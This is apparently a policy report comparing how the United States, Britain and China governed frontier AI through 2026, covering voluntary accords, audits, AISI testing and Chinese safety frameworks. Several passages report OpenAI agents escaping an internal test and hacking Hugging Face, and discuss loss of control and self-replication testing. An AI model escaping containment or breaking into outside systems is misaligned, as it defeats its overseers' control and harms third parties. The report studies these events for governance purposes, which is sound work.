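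The leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, would build a system for companies to alert the government to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards). The new demand rests on a warning with no stated penalty, whereas Biden had required reports under a named statute.

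The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects: cyber threats, including those to critical infrastructure; biological risks and other dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". The third brings the federal government closer to studying loss of control than the plan did. According to a White House account, new laws and rules were not on the agenda of the task force's first meeting.

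On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines for the September promises. SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, was now listed instead of xAI, which had been in the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines given in a White House statement.

| Layer | What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
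| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External audit | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

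The dates make the accord much easier to check. By February an outsider should be able to ask each company who its auditor is and whether the board committee has met. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The companies need only "aim" to hold the board meeting. The controls are supposed to monitor "critical areas" that had not yet been fully defined, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The companies will therefore be writing minimum standards for controls whose scope is still open. The dates did not change the accord's legal position. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding".

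### The argument over self-regulation

Trump defended self-regulation by telling reporters that frontier models are very complex and hard for an outsider to "get into", and he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He would rely on the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with crimes committed with AI. Johnson said that technology had advanced so quickly that an earlier House report on AI, with its proposals for legislation, was obsolete, and that consensus was elusive. The accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, faster than bills usually move through Congress.

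Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more guarded. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, he called the commitment "in many ways a positive step" and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. A company that spends money on safety when its competitors don't may fall behind, and agreeing on a common minimum solves that problem. The benefit is smaller if large developers stay outside the agreement, as Microsoft and Amazon did.

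The case weakened on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI already had people who could see the danger, and an internal team, the accord's second layer, would help only if executives listened to it. The board committee is meant to address this by giving the team and the auditors someone else to report to.

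In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" among developers would reduce harm. He thinks companies make unsafe decisions because other people bear the consequences, which a promise without penalties does not change.

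The most specific objection concerns the audits and comes from Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that audits companies' security and AI controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomed the accord but noted that it does not define who is qualified to assess a model, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, and then show customers a favourable report.

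Desai wanted minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships beforehand, published methods and independent review of the auditors' quality. Her firm sells accredited audits and would gain from a rule requiring them, but her objection is sound. Financial auditors developed standards of independence over decades because the company that pays for an audit usually prefers a clean one, and an AI developer has the same preference. The companies have four weeks to hire auditors before the December deadline, and no such standards are in place.

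### Congress, the states and chip exports

The administration set out its own legislative programme in the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence of March 2026. It asked Congress to protect children, deal with the effects of data centres on local communities, prevent censorship and train workers. Its most contested request was for a national AI standard that would override some state laws. Little of the framework concerns dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service cites a recommendation to make plans, in consultation with industry, to "mitigate potential concerns" from frontier models if necessary.

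Congress had more demanding proposals before it. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, contained rules on transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models. In June, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) examined provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. At the end of September, however, Duball described Congress as at an impasse, with Trump still opposed to federal legislation, so the accord took the place of a statute.

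California has had a transparency law for frontier AI developers, SB 53, since 2025. How the state implements it will have consequences well beyond California, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026). The law has already come up in a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer-fraud statute and argue, citing SB 53, that the company cannot defend itself by saying its models acted autonomously.

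The administration has also worked against state AI rules. An order of December 2025 set up a process to identify state AI policies to challenge and tied it to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. This went further than the plan, which had relied on funding. If courts strike down such laws or Congress preempts them before any federal duty exists, developers will have fewer legal obligations on catastrophic risk than they had when Trump published the plan.

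The plan had called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls. The Wilson Center judged in August 2026 that the administration had not yet made major changes to the Biden-era controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines.

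## United Kingdom: state testing of models and the law that was promised

Britain's testing institute is better funded than the American one but has the same weakness, which is that developers decide whether to give it access to their models. Before the 2024 election the Labour Party promised to regulate the leading developers by law. By December 2026 its government had introduced no such law, and the business secretary had argued publicly against one.

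### From a worry to an institute

The *National AI Strategy* of 2021 stated concern about non-aligned general AI and an intention to study how to prevent catastrophes. It gave officials no way to find out whether a particular model was dangerous. That omission was smaller then than it seems now, because ChatGPT was still more than a year from release.

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, describes it as the first state-sponsored body of its kind. Its creation turned the vague intention of 2021 into an assigned, funded task. Sunak did this without legislation, which probably helped him move fast but left the institute with no power over the companies whose models it was meant to test.

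Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that within months the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had found that the institute was unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, which was supposed to be a focus of its work. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused, because it considered a refusal a breach of what companies had agreed at the Bletchley summit. The agreement was voluntary, so bad publicity was one of the few penalties available.

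### The plan of January 2025

The Labour government elected in July 2024 commissioned a new plan from Matt Clifford, who also advised the prime minister on AI. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology [DSIT], 2025) is formally an independent report, but the government later counted the report's 50 recommendations as government commitments, so they can be graded like those in any other national strategy.

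Most of the plan is about growth. Clifford thought Britain would risk more by investing and preparing too little than by doing too much, and he wanted the government to be "on the side of innovators". Only a few passages bear on catastrophic risk. The most important is action 23, under which the government would keep supporting and expanding the safety institute and "act quickly to provide clarity on how frontier models will be regulated". Clifford added that any such regulation should, as a top priority, preserve the trust and collaboration the institute had built with developers.

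The plan is much more specific about building compute. It gives the government six months to produce a long-term infrastructure plan with a ten-year investment commitment, and calls for at least a twentyfold expansion of public research computing by 2030. It also proposes special zones where data centres would get faster planning approval and clean power. Clifford did not propose that the state monitor who trains large models in those data centres. The closest recommendation, Action 5, concerns the security of the facilities.

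The plan's accountability measures also mostly promote growth. Action 28 would require every regulator to publish an annual account of how it had enabled AI-driven innovation. If regulators proved too cautious, the plan recommends that the government consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could license trials of AI products and override the rules of individual sectors. The plan would not require regulators to publish a similar account of what they had done about serious risks.

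A year later, DSIT published a progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026). The table compares its contents with the commitments most relevant to frontier risk and regulation.

| Action | Commitment in January 2025 | Grade | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reduce security risks to AI infrastructure, working with the intelligence services | Intention | New research programme on secure AI computing |
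| 20 | Set up a headhunting team within a year, possibly recruiting for AISI | Task with a date | Team at work; AISI has over 100 technical staff |
| 23 | Support and expand AISI | Assigned task | £240 million; 30 frontier models tested |
| 23 | Clarify quickly how frontier models will be regulated | Intention | Not mentioned |
| 28 | Make regulators report each year on AI-driven growth | Assigned task | Reports yet to begin |
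| 29 | Invest in tools and grants for checking AI systems | Intention | £11 million fund, opening in spring 2026 |

The government judged that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. The progress report does not list the other twelve, but refers readers to an online dashboard for the status of each action. It suggests that at least two pieces of regulatory work were unfinished. Regulators had yet to publish their plans and start annual reporting, and the report describes no reform of the copyright rules on text and data mining, which Clifford, in action 24, had wanted the government to resolve urgently.

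Ministers had given the institute money and staff but had not provided any of the promised clarity about how the law would treat developers of frontier models, although Clifford had put both in the same action. A score out of 50 does not show how serious such an omission is, because it gives a scholarship programme the same weight as the rules for the most dangerous models.

### What the institute can and cannot do

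The British body became the AI Security Institute a month after Clifford's plan came out. Official descriptions of its work hardly changed, though the new name might suggest a narrower job. Clifford had listed model evaluations, foundational safety and societal resilience. The 2025 Spending Review provided £240 million over several years for frontier model testing and the same two other areas.

The money has bought expertise that few governments have. DSIT reported that the headhunting team included recruiters from X and Google DeepMind and had hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. AISI had ten papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. It also chairs the international network of state testing bodies. The total of 30 tested models is harder to interpret because DSIT did not separate tests before release from those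 afterwards, or report whether any developer changed a model as a result.

People also move from government to the companies. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about Clifford's appointment to a global lobbying role at Anthropic. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she objected that he intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research, much of it involving AI. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what safeguards ministers had put in place. Clifford had finished the action plan well before the appointment. But a country with few frontier AI experts will keep having this problem, because the companies want to hire the officials who understand them best.

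The clearest official account of AISI's limits is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by a different group of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee praises the institute's "invaluable work" but notes that it "is not a regulator". The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The lack of this last guarantee matters most when a model is dangerous, because ministers have no general power to stop its release.

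Access also seems to depend partly on the US government. When the British government announced in October 2026 that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, it said this followed work with leading developers and the US government. The US role is unsurprising because most of the developers are American, but it means Britain could lose early access to a model after a dispute with either the developers or the US government.

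### The law promised in 2024

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". According to Rough, the new government made a similar commitment that July in the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation. The promise was unusually well targeted, because it would have put legal duties on the few companies whose models might cause a catastrophe and left alone the thousands of businesses that merely use AI. But it had no date, so it was only an intention, and the government has not introduced a bill.

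Parliament did pass a narrower measure in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content. They had not used the power by mid-October. It does not fit neatly into the five grades because Parliament has legislated, but developers have no duties under the power until ministers make regulations.

Keir Starmer's government made growth the main purpose of its AI policy. His foreword to the January 2026 progress report mentioned "the highest standards of safety" but no frontier AI bill. Andy Burnham replaced him in July 2026 and prioritised the cost of living, regional devolution and social care. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reported that the new prime minister had scattered responsibility for technology across government, and that experts were divided over the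 change.

Burnham abolished the technology department, which had published the action plan and the progress report. According to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026), ministers admitted in September that parts of it had still not been assigned to another department. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now works from the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and the "digital" brief went to the culture department.

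This arrangement has arguments in its favour, since Narayan attends Cabinet and the Cabinet Office is well placed to make other departments cooperate in an emergency. But a complicated bill usually needs one department that backs it and has the staff to draft it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) found a similar problem among regulators, many of which are responsible for some kind of harm from AI but which nobody coordinates. The committee also complained that existing law does not target the people who create and shape AI systems.

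By then the case for a law had become more urgent. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. In her letter, Onwurah asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from frontier companies were still enough. Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, wrote about AI regulation twelve days later.

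In his reply to Byrne, Narayan (2026) denied having sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation and enclosed an article he had written for *The Times*. He wrote that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This is weaker than the manifesto because it leaves a law possible without promising one, and it is best graded as a statement of concern. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that wanted to lead on AI regulation but could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

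### The measures of 12 October

Narayan gave a fuller answer in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. The accompanying announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), is the government's most detailed statement on catastrophic risk since Burnham took office.

The firmest commitment is on cyber defence, where ministers said they would extend the work of two pilots that had used frontier models to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. This work protects public services from attackers who use AI, but it does not restrict AI developers.

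The rest is mostly at the level of intention:

- The government would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI-related risks.
- AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which might spread faster and more widely than the emergencies that governments normally plan for.
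- Officials would examine how organisations could identify and report near misses.
- Ministers would give details "in the coming months" of support for AI verification, meaning ways to check companies' claims about how they built and tested their systems.

Unlike the American action plan, the Cabinet Office's announcement names loss of control. In 2021 the British government treated non-aligned AI as a distant possibility, and five years later ministers were discussing loss of control as a reason to amend a bill.

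Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary", without specifying what would make it necessary. He asked developers, but did not require them, to listen to their own scientists, investigate unexpected behaviour, and not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. A binding rule against releasing such systems would be one of the strongest in the world.

### A new clause in the cyber bill

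A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to the bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment's official purpose is to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set the detailed rules in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

Smith (2026) describes much broader powers in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical comment piece for UnHerd. She says ministers would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their own models, and that companies that refused could face sanctions. Both descriptions can be right if the clause creates wide powers and lets ministers decide later how much of them to use.

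The powers would reach developers through their customers. If an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, Smith explains, the model and its developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier. This gives Britain some legal hold over a company in California or Hangzhou, but the coverage is odd for catastrophic risk. A modest model that helps run a power station might qualify, while a far more capable one that no essential service had adopted might not. A model still in training has no customers through which the powers could reach it. The EU's compute threshold has its own faults, but it at least covers models based on the compute used to train them.

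Smith complained most strongly about the lack of scrutiny. The government had tabled the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and she expected only one day for any real examination of it. The business committee had announced, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), that it would assess the proposed protections against the evidence it was hearing. It published its report only six days before the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. On 28 November, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as progressing through Parliament.

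Developers may have no new duties for some time after the bill becomes law, because ministers must first consult and write the regulations. The power in the Crime and Policing Act remains unused, which is a reason not to expect them quickly. Still, this is the closest the government has come to a legal duty on frontier developers, and it came through a cybersecurity bill instead of the law Labour had promised.

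### Ten gaps

The business committee began its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. Members then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning AISI and senior officials. Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs sit on the committee.

Their report identifies ten gaps in the British framework. The table pairs each with the nearest measure the government had taken or announced.

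| Gap identified by the committee | Nearest government measure |
|---|---|
| I. Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | None |
| II. Statutory powers for access to models | Voluntary access for AISI; possible inspections under the cyber bill |
| III. Independent verification of safety claims | £11 million assurance fund; more support promised |
| IV. Controls on internal deployment, training and containment | Request to investigate unexpected behaviour |
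| V. Safety evidence before release | Request not to release systems that companies cannot control |
| VI. Mandatory incident reporting | Study of how to report near misses |
| VII. Power to restrict or halt deployment | No general power |
| VIII. Safeguards for irreversible release | None |
| IX. Liability and redress | Existing law, which the human rights committee called "patchy and confused" |
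| X. Protection for whistleblowers | Existing protection, which the business committee found insufficient |

The fourth gap gets too little attention. Proposals for frontier laws tend to concentrate on release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal evaluation, so a check just before release would have come too late. To prevent such an incident, a state would need some visibility into what companies do with models during training and testing. Any British oversight of compute would also belong at this stage.

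Irreversible release means publishing an open, downloadable model. The committee observed that Chinese developers increasingly do this, and that such models are easy to adopt and hard to control once released. A British power to halt deployment would have little effect on a model already downloaded to thousands of computers. It could be more useful against a company that runs its model on its own servers and sells access to British customers.

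The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee did not think one statute could close all ten gaps. It suggested that five approaches might be needed together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is closest to Labour's original promise. It would also make developers work out what safety requires, which suits a technology that changes faster than Parliament can amend a list of tests.

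The MPs presented this as a policy for growth. They cited estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that Britain would get the full benefit only if people trusted the technology. Clifford had also written that good regulation could help adoption. But he treated the existing light-touch approach as a strength to protect, whereas the committee thought recent incidents had already damaged trust.

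### Reynolds's objection

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a domestic law less than three weeks after the committee reported. He argued that the UK could not slow the most advanced AI by itself and that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models. His remarks followed a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the prime minister (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

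His worry about access has some basis. The committee itself acknowledged that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. A company facing an expensive test in a medium-sized market could launch in Britain late or not at all. British businesses would then lose a useful product, and defenders might lose a tool for finding software flaws that attackers abroad still had. Developers could also become less willing to share models voluntarily with AISI, which was Clifford's concern in 2025.

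Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the US. Smith uses these numbers to warn against more regulation, but they can also be read as evidence that regulation has a limited effect. Britain had no frontier AI law, so its delays must have had other causes. The EU has a binding law with heavy fines, and its figure was only four percentage points higher. A stricter British law could have a larger effect because Britain is a smaller market than the EU, but the comparison does not suggest that companies would abandon the country.

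Britain can also lose access to AI models even if it passes no law regulating them. The American export control on Anthropic's model in June 2026 restricted people who were not US persons, whatever the rules in their own countries.

The objection also does not apply equally to all ten gaps. It is strongest against compulsory testing before release, because a company can avoid the test by staying out of Britain. It is much weaker against protecting whistleblowers in the London offices of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or requiring companies that already serve British hospitals to report serious incidents. In its own amendment to the cyber bill, the government assumes that Britain can impose at least some obligations on foreign developers. Reynolds could reasonably reply that conditions on supplying a power station are easier to enforce than a general rule for frontier models.

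In the meantime, Britain benefits from whatever American companies do under their voluntary accord with the White House, but the accord gives British officials no right to see an audit or to object to a release. An international agreement would address Reynolds's point that no country can do this alone. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and the committee has called for evidence on how the government could use the presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.

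## China: development plans and safety frameworks

Since August 2023, China has required companies to register their models and pass a security assessment before offering the Chinese public an AI service that could influence opinion. British ministers have put off writing this kind of rule. The Chinese assessment mostly checks the model's output, including whether its answers are politically acceptable. Nearly all the Chinese texts that discuss AI-assisted weapons or loss of control are plans or technical guidance, which do not bind developers.

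### How a vague plan can direct a ministry

The Communist Party's leaders, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the national legislature issue plans and opinions that set the direction for ministries and provinces. Companies must obey laws and ministerial regulations. Standards committees write voluntary technical guidance, which regulators can later make mandatory.

The five-year plan is among the most authoritative of these documents. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the outline of the 15th plan in March 2026, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) from USCC, a US congressional commission. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls it a "central orienting document" for policy through 2030. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026) explains that such plans influence budgets, regulators' agendas and officials'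 incentives for years. Even a sentence with no deadline can therefore lead to action, because a ministry can use it to justify asking for money and starting to draft.

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that China should set up "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. The State Council used very similar words in August, as did the five-year plan the following March. At that month's legislative session, the state planning commission called for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks, and the justice minister promised to speed up research and legislation on AI.

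TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, published draft emergency guidelines for generative AI in December 2024, four months before Xi spoke. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, uses the committee's technical expertise to keep its influence over AI safety, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

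The five grades therefore fit Chinese plans less well than British or American ones. An intention in a State Council document may be more likely to become a rule than the same words in a British strategy, but it can also stay an intention for years. In 2026 the legislature's standing committee promised to strengthen "legislative research" on AI, in nearly the same words as the year before, and aisafetychina reported no sign that a comprehensive AI law was imminent.

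### The main texts and their grades

The table gives a grade for the strongest passage on catastrophic risk in each of the main plans and frameworks. The last row adds the binding regulation for comparison.

| Text | Issued by | Strongest relevant passage | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) | State Council | Have the ability to assess and control AI security by 2025 | Intention |
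| Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025) | Chinese government | Build risk testing and share information on threats | Intention |
| "AI Plus" opinions (August 2025) | State Council | Set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Intention |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | TC260 and the national computer emergency team | Prevent loss of control | Intention |
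| 15th Five-Year Plan (March 2026) | National People's Congress | Manage risk over the whole life of an AI system | Intention |
| Interim Measures on generative AI (August 2023) | Cyberspace Administration | Register models and assess them before release | Legal duty, mainly on content |

The 2017 plan was a growth strategy meant to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its security goal had a target date of 2025, but no agency was responsible for it and the plan did not specify how to measure it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Calero which found that China's early governance proposals were ambitious but vague. More recent proposals assign clearer roles, though some ambiguity remains.

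China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The plan is addressed to other governments, companies and international bodies as much as to Chinese officials. Because China cannot assign tasks to foreign governments, the plan consists of proposals for cooperation, including shared work on testing and emergencies.

The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions are about spreading AI through the economy. They set targets for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but the safety passage has no numerical targets. The risks it lists are opaque models, false output and algorithmic discrimination, none of which is catastrophic in itself.

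### Weapons and loss of control in Framework 2.0

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers catastrophic risk in more detail than any other official Chinese text. TC260 published the first version in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. Sheehan and Singer (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, found that version 2.0 keeps the Party's "unwavering focus" on the risks of information content but covers a significantly wider range of dangers, including the misuse of AI for CBRN weapons. It also addresses the spread of open-source models.

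The framework uses "loss of control" in two senses, which are easy to confuse in translation. One is a misuse risk involving knowledge. China Daily reported that the framework lists loss of control over the "knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The argument is that developers train models on very broad data, which may include the basics of weapons science, so a user might extract information that states have tried to restrict.

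The other, more usual sense is an AI system escaping human control. The framework makes preventing this a governance principle and calls for more international consensus on how to deal with it. An addendum on trustworthy AI requires ultimate human control. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that the new principle must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. The 2025 American action plan has no comparable passage.

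Version 2.0 also introduces a way to grade risks by a system's application, scale and level of intelligence. Regulators could use these grades to put stricter rules on the most capable models. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European standards office in China, notes that the technical recommendations are specific to each stage of a system's life. The framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores the recommendations breaks no law. It is best graded as an intention, although it is more detailed than any of the plans.

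### The five-year plan of 2026

The 15th plan mentions AI 30 times, mostly in connection with economic growth. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that the plan promises "extraordinary measures" to support China's bid to lead in AI and other technologies. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), by contrast, found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country with so many leading models. The plan's treatment of artificial general intelligence supports Caixin's view, since the drafters wrote only of "exploring pathways" towards it.

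The 14th plan mentioned AI safety technology only briefly. The new one has safety passages in several sections, which call for stronger registration of algorithms, more security assessment, better laws and ethics guidelines, and risk management throughout an AI system's life. This adds political weight to existing rules. But the only risks the plan gives as examples are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches", and none of the safety passages requires testing models for their ability to help build a weapon.

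aisafetychina thinks general wording is sensible in a document that has to last five years, and considers the amount of safety content notable for an economic plan. That is fair. The drafters were specific where they wanted to be, however, and named multimodal models, agents and swarm intelligence among their technical priorities.

### What a model must pass before release

Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, providers of public-facing generative AI with "public opinion or social mobilization capabilities" have to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They have to show that a model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. In April 2025 the authorities added a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, with concrete criteria for the assessment. It covers 31 categories of risk and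 applies from the collection of training data to monitoring after release. The standard is only recommended, but companies that need to pass the assessment have a good reason to follow it.

These content tests check whether the model's answers to a tester's questions are acceptable. A test for dangerous capabilities measures what the model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it. Zhang and colleagues describe three methods: questions on dangerous knowledge, tasks with many steps that the model must complete by itself, and studies of how much a model helps people compared with their other tools.

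A model that refuses to discuss pathogens would pass a content test even if it knew enough to help someone make one. This matters especially in China, where leading developers publish models for anyone to download, because users can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing. A small model, by contrast, might fail the content test over an answer about Chinese history while being unable to do serious harm.

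The timing of the assessment also leaves a gap, because the Interim Measures cover services offered to the public, not models that a company is still training or uses only internally. The British business committee found the same gap in the UK's framework.

Even so, China, unlike Britain and the US, already requires a regulator to review a model before its release, and developers are used to complying. Adding a test for biological or hacking ability would therefore be a smaller step in China than in Britain. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators add such tests. They also recommend requiring each frontier developer to keep a safety policy that states in advance which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

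### Dangerous-capability tests by choice

Chinese developers and institutes do some of this testing voluntarily. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with adversarial tests. The China AI Safety and Development Association convened the session that updated the text in July 2025, when five more companies signed. The new version commits signatories to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields".

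The association is China's nearest equivalent to a national AI safety institute, but it represents China at meetings rather than testing models as AISI does. Geopolitechs expected a new world AI organisation proposed by Beijing to replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety abroad, so it is unclear how long the association will keep this role.

The closest Chinese work to AISI's comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025, the laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework that sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A model near a yellow line would need more safeguards and oversight. If a model crossed a red line, for example by making harmful biological agents easier to acquire, this could lead to limits on its development or release. The framework is only an example that companies may choose to adopt. The laboratory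 has also tested models for frontier risks with methods similar to those used in Britain and the US.

Chinese AI companies have published little about their risk evaluations or safety frameworks. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without disclosing the results. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments has published the safety framework it promised. In all, eight of the 20 signatories, including Western companies, failed to keep this promise.

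State-linked researchers have run at least one test for dangerous capabilities. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen. It judged two of them high risk, partly because of how often people without expertise could use them to produce complete attack code. The test was research, not a condition for releasing the models.

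Support for going further is growing among Chinese companies and experts. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax as well as foreign institutions, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set thresholds in advance and remain able to shut a system down. The writing group states that the report does not represent the position of any individual, institution or country, so it does not commit Beijing or any of those companies.

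### Emergency planning and the OpenClaw case

China has gone further in planning for AI emergencies. In February 2025 the government listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents in its National Emergency Response Plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because the plan also lists network data security, and an AI incident could be much less serious than a mass-casualty event.

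TC260's guidelines for providers of generative AI, issued in September 2025, are more practical. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and they follow the four phases in China's emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They recommend that providers prepare for incidents, monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time, and review their own response afterwards. In October 2025 the legislature added language on AI risk monitoring and assessment to the Cybersecurity Law.

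In early 2026, the rapid spread of an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw through Chinese technology companies and local governments tested, on a small scale, how quickly the authorities could respond. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. The industry alliance told organisations to watch for abnormal behaviour and shut the agent down if they found any.

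Officials showed that they could act quickly against a risky system, but they did so as managers of state bodies. A ban on using a program in government offices would not stop a developer from training or releasing a dangerous model. Zhang and colleagues judge that measures to reduce catastrophic risk during research and development "remain underdeveloped".

### Compute

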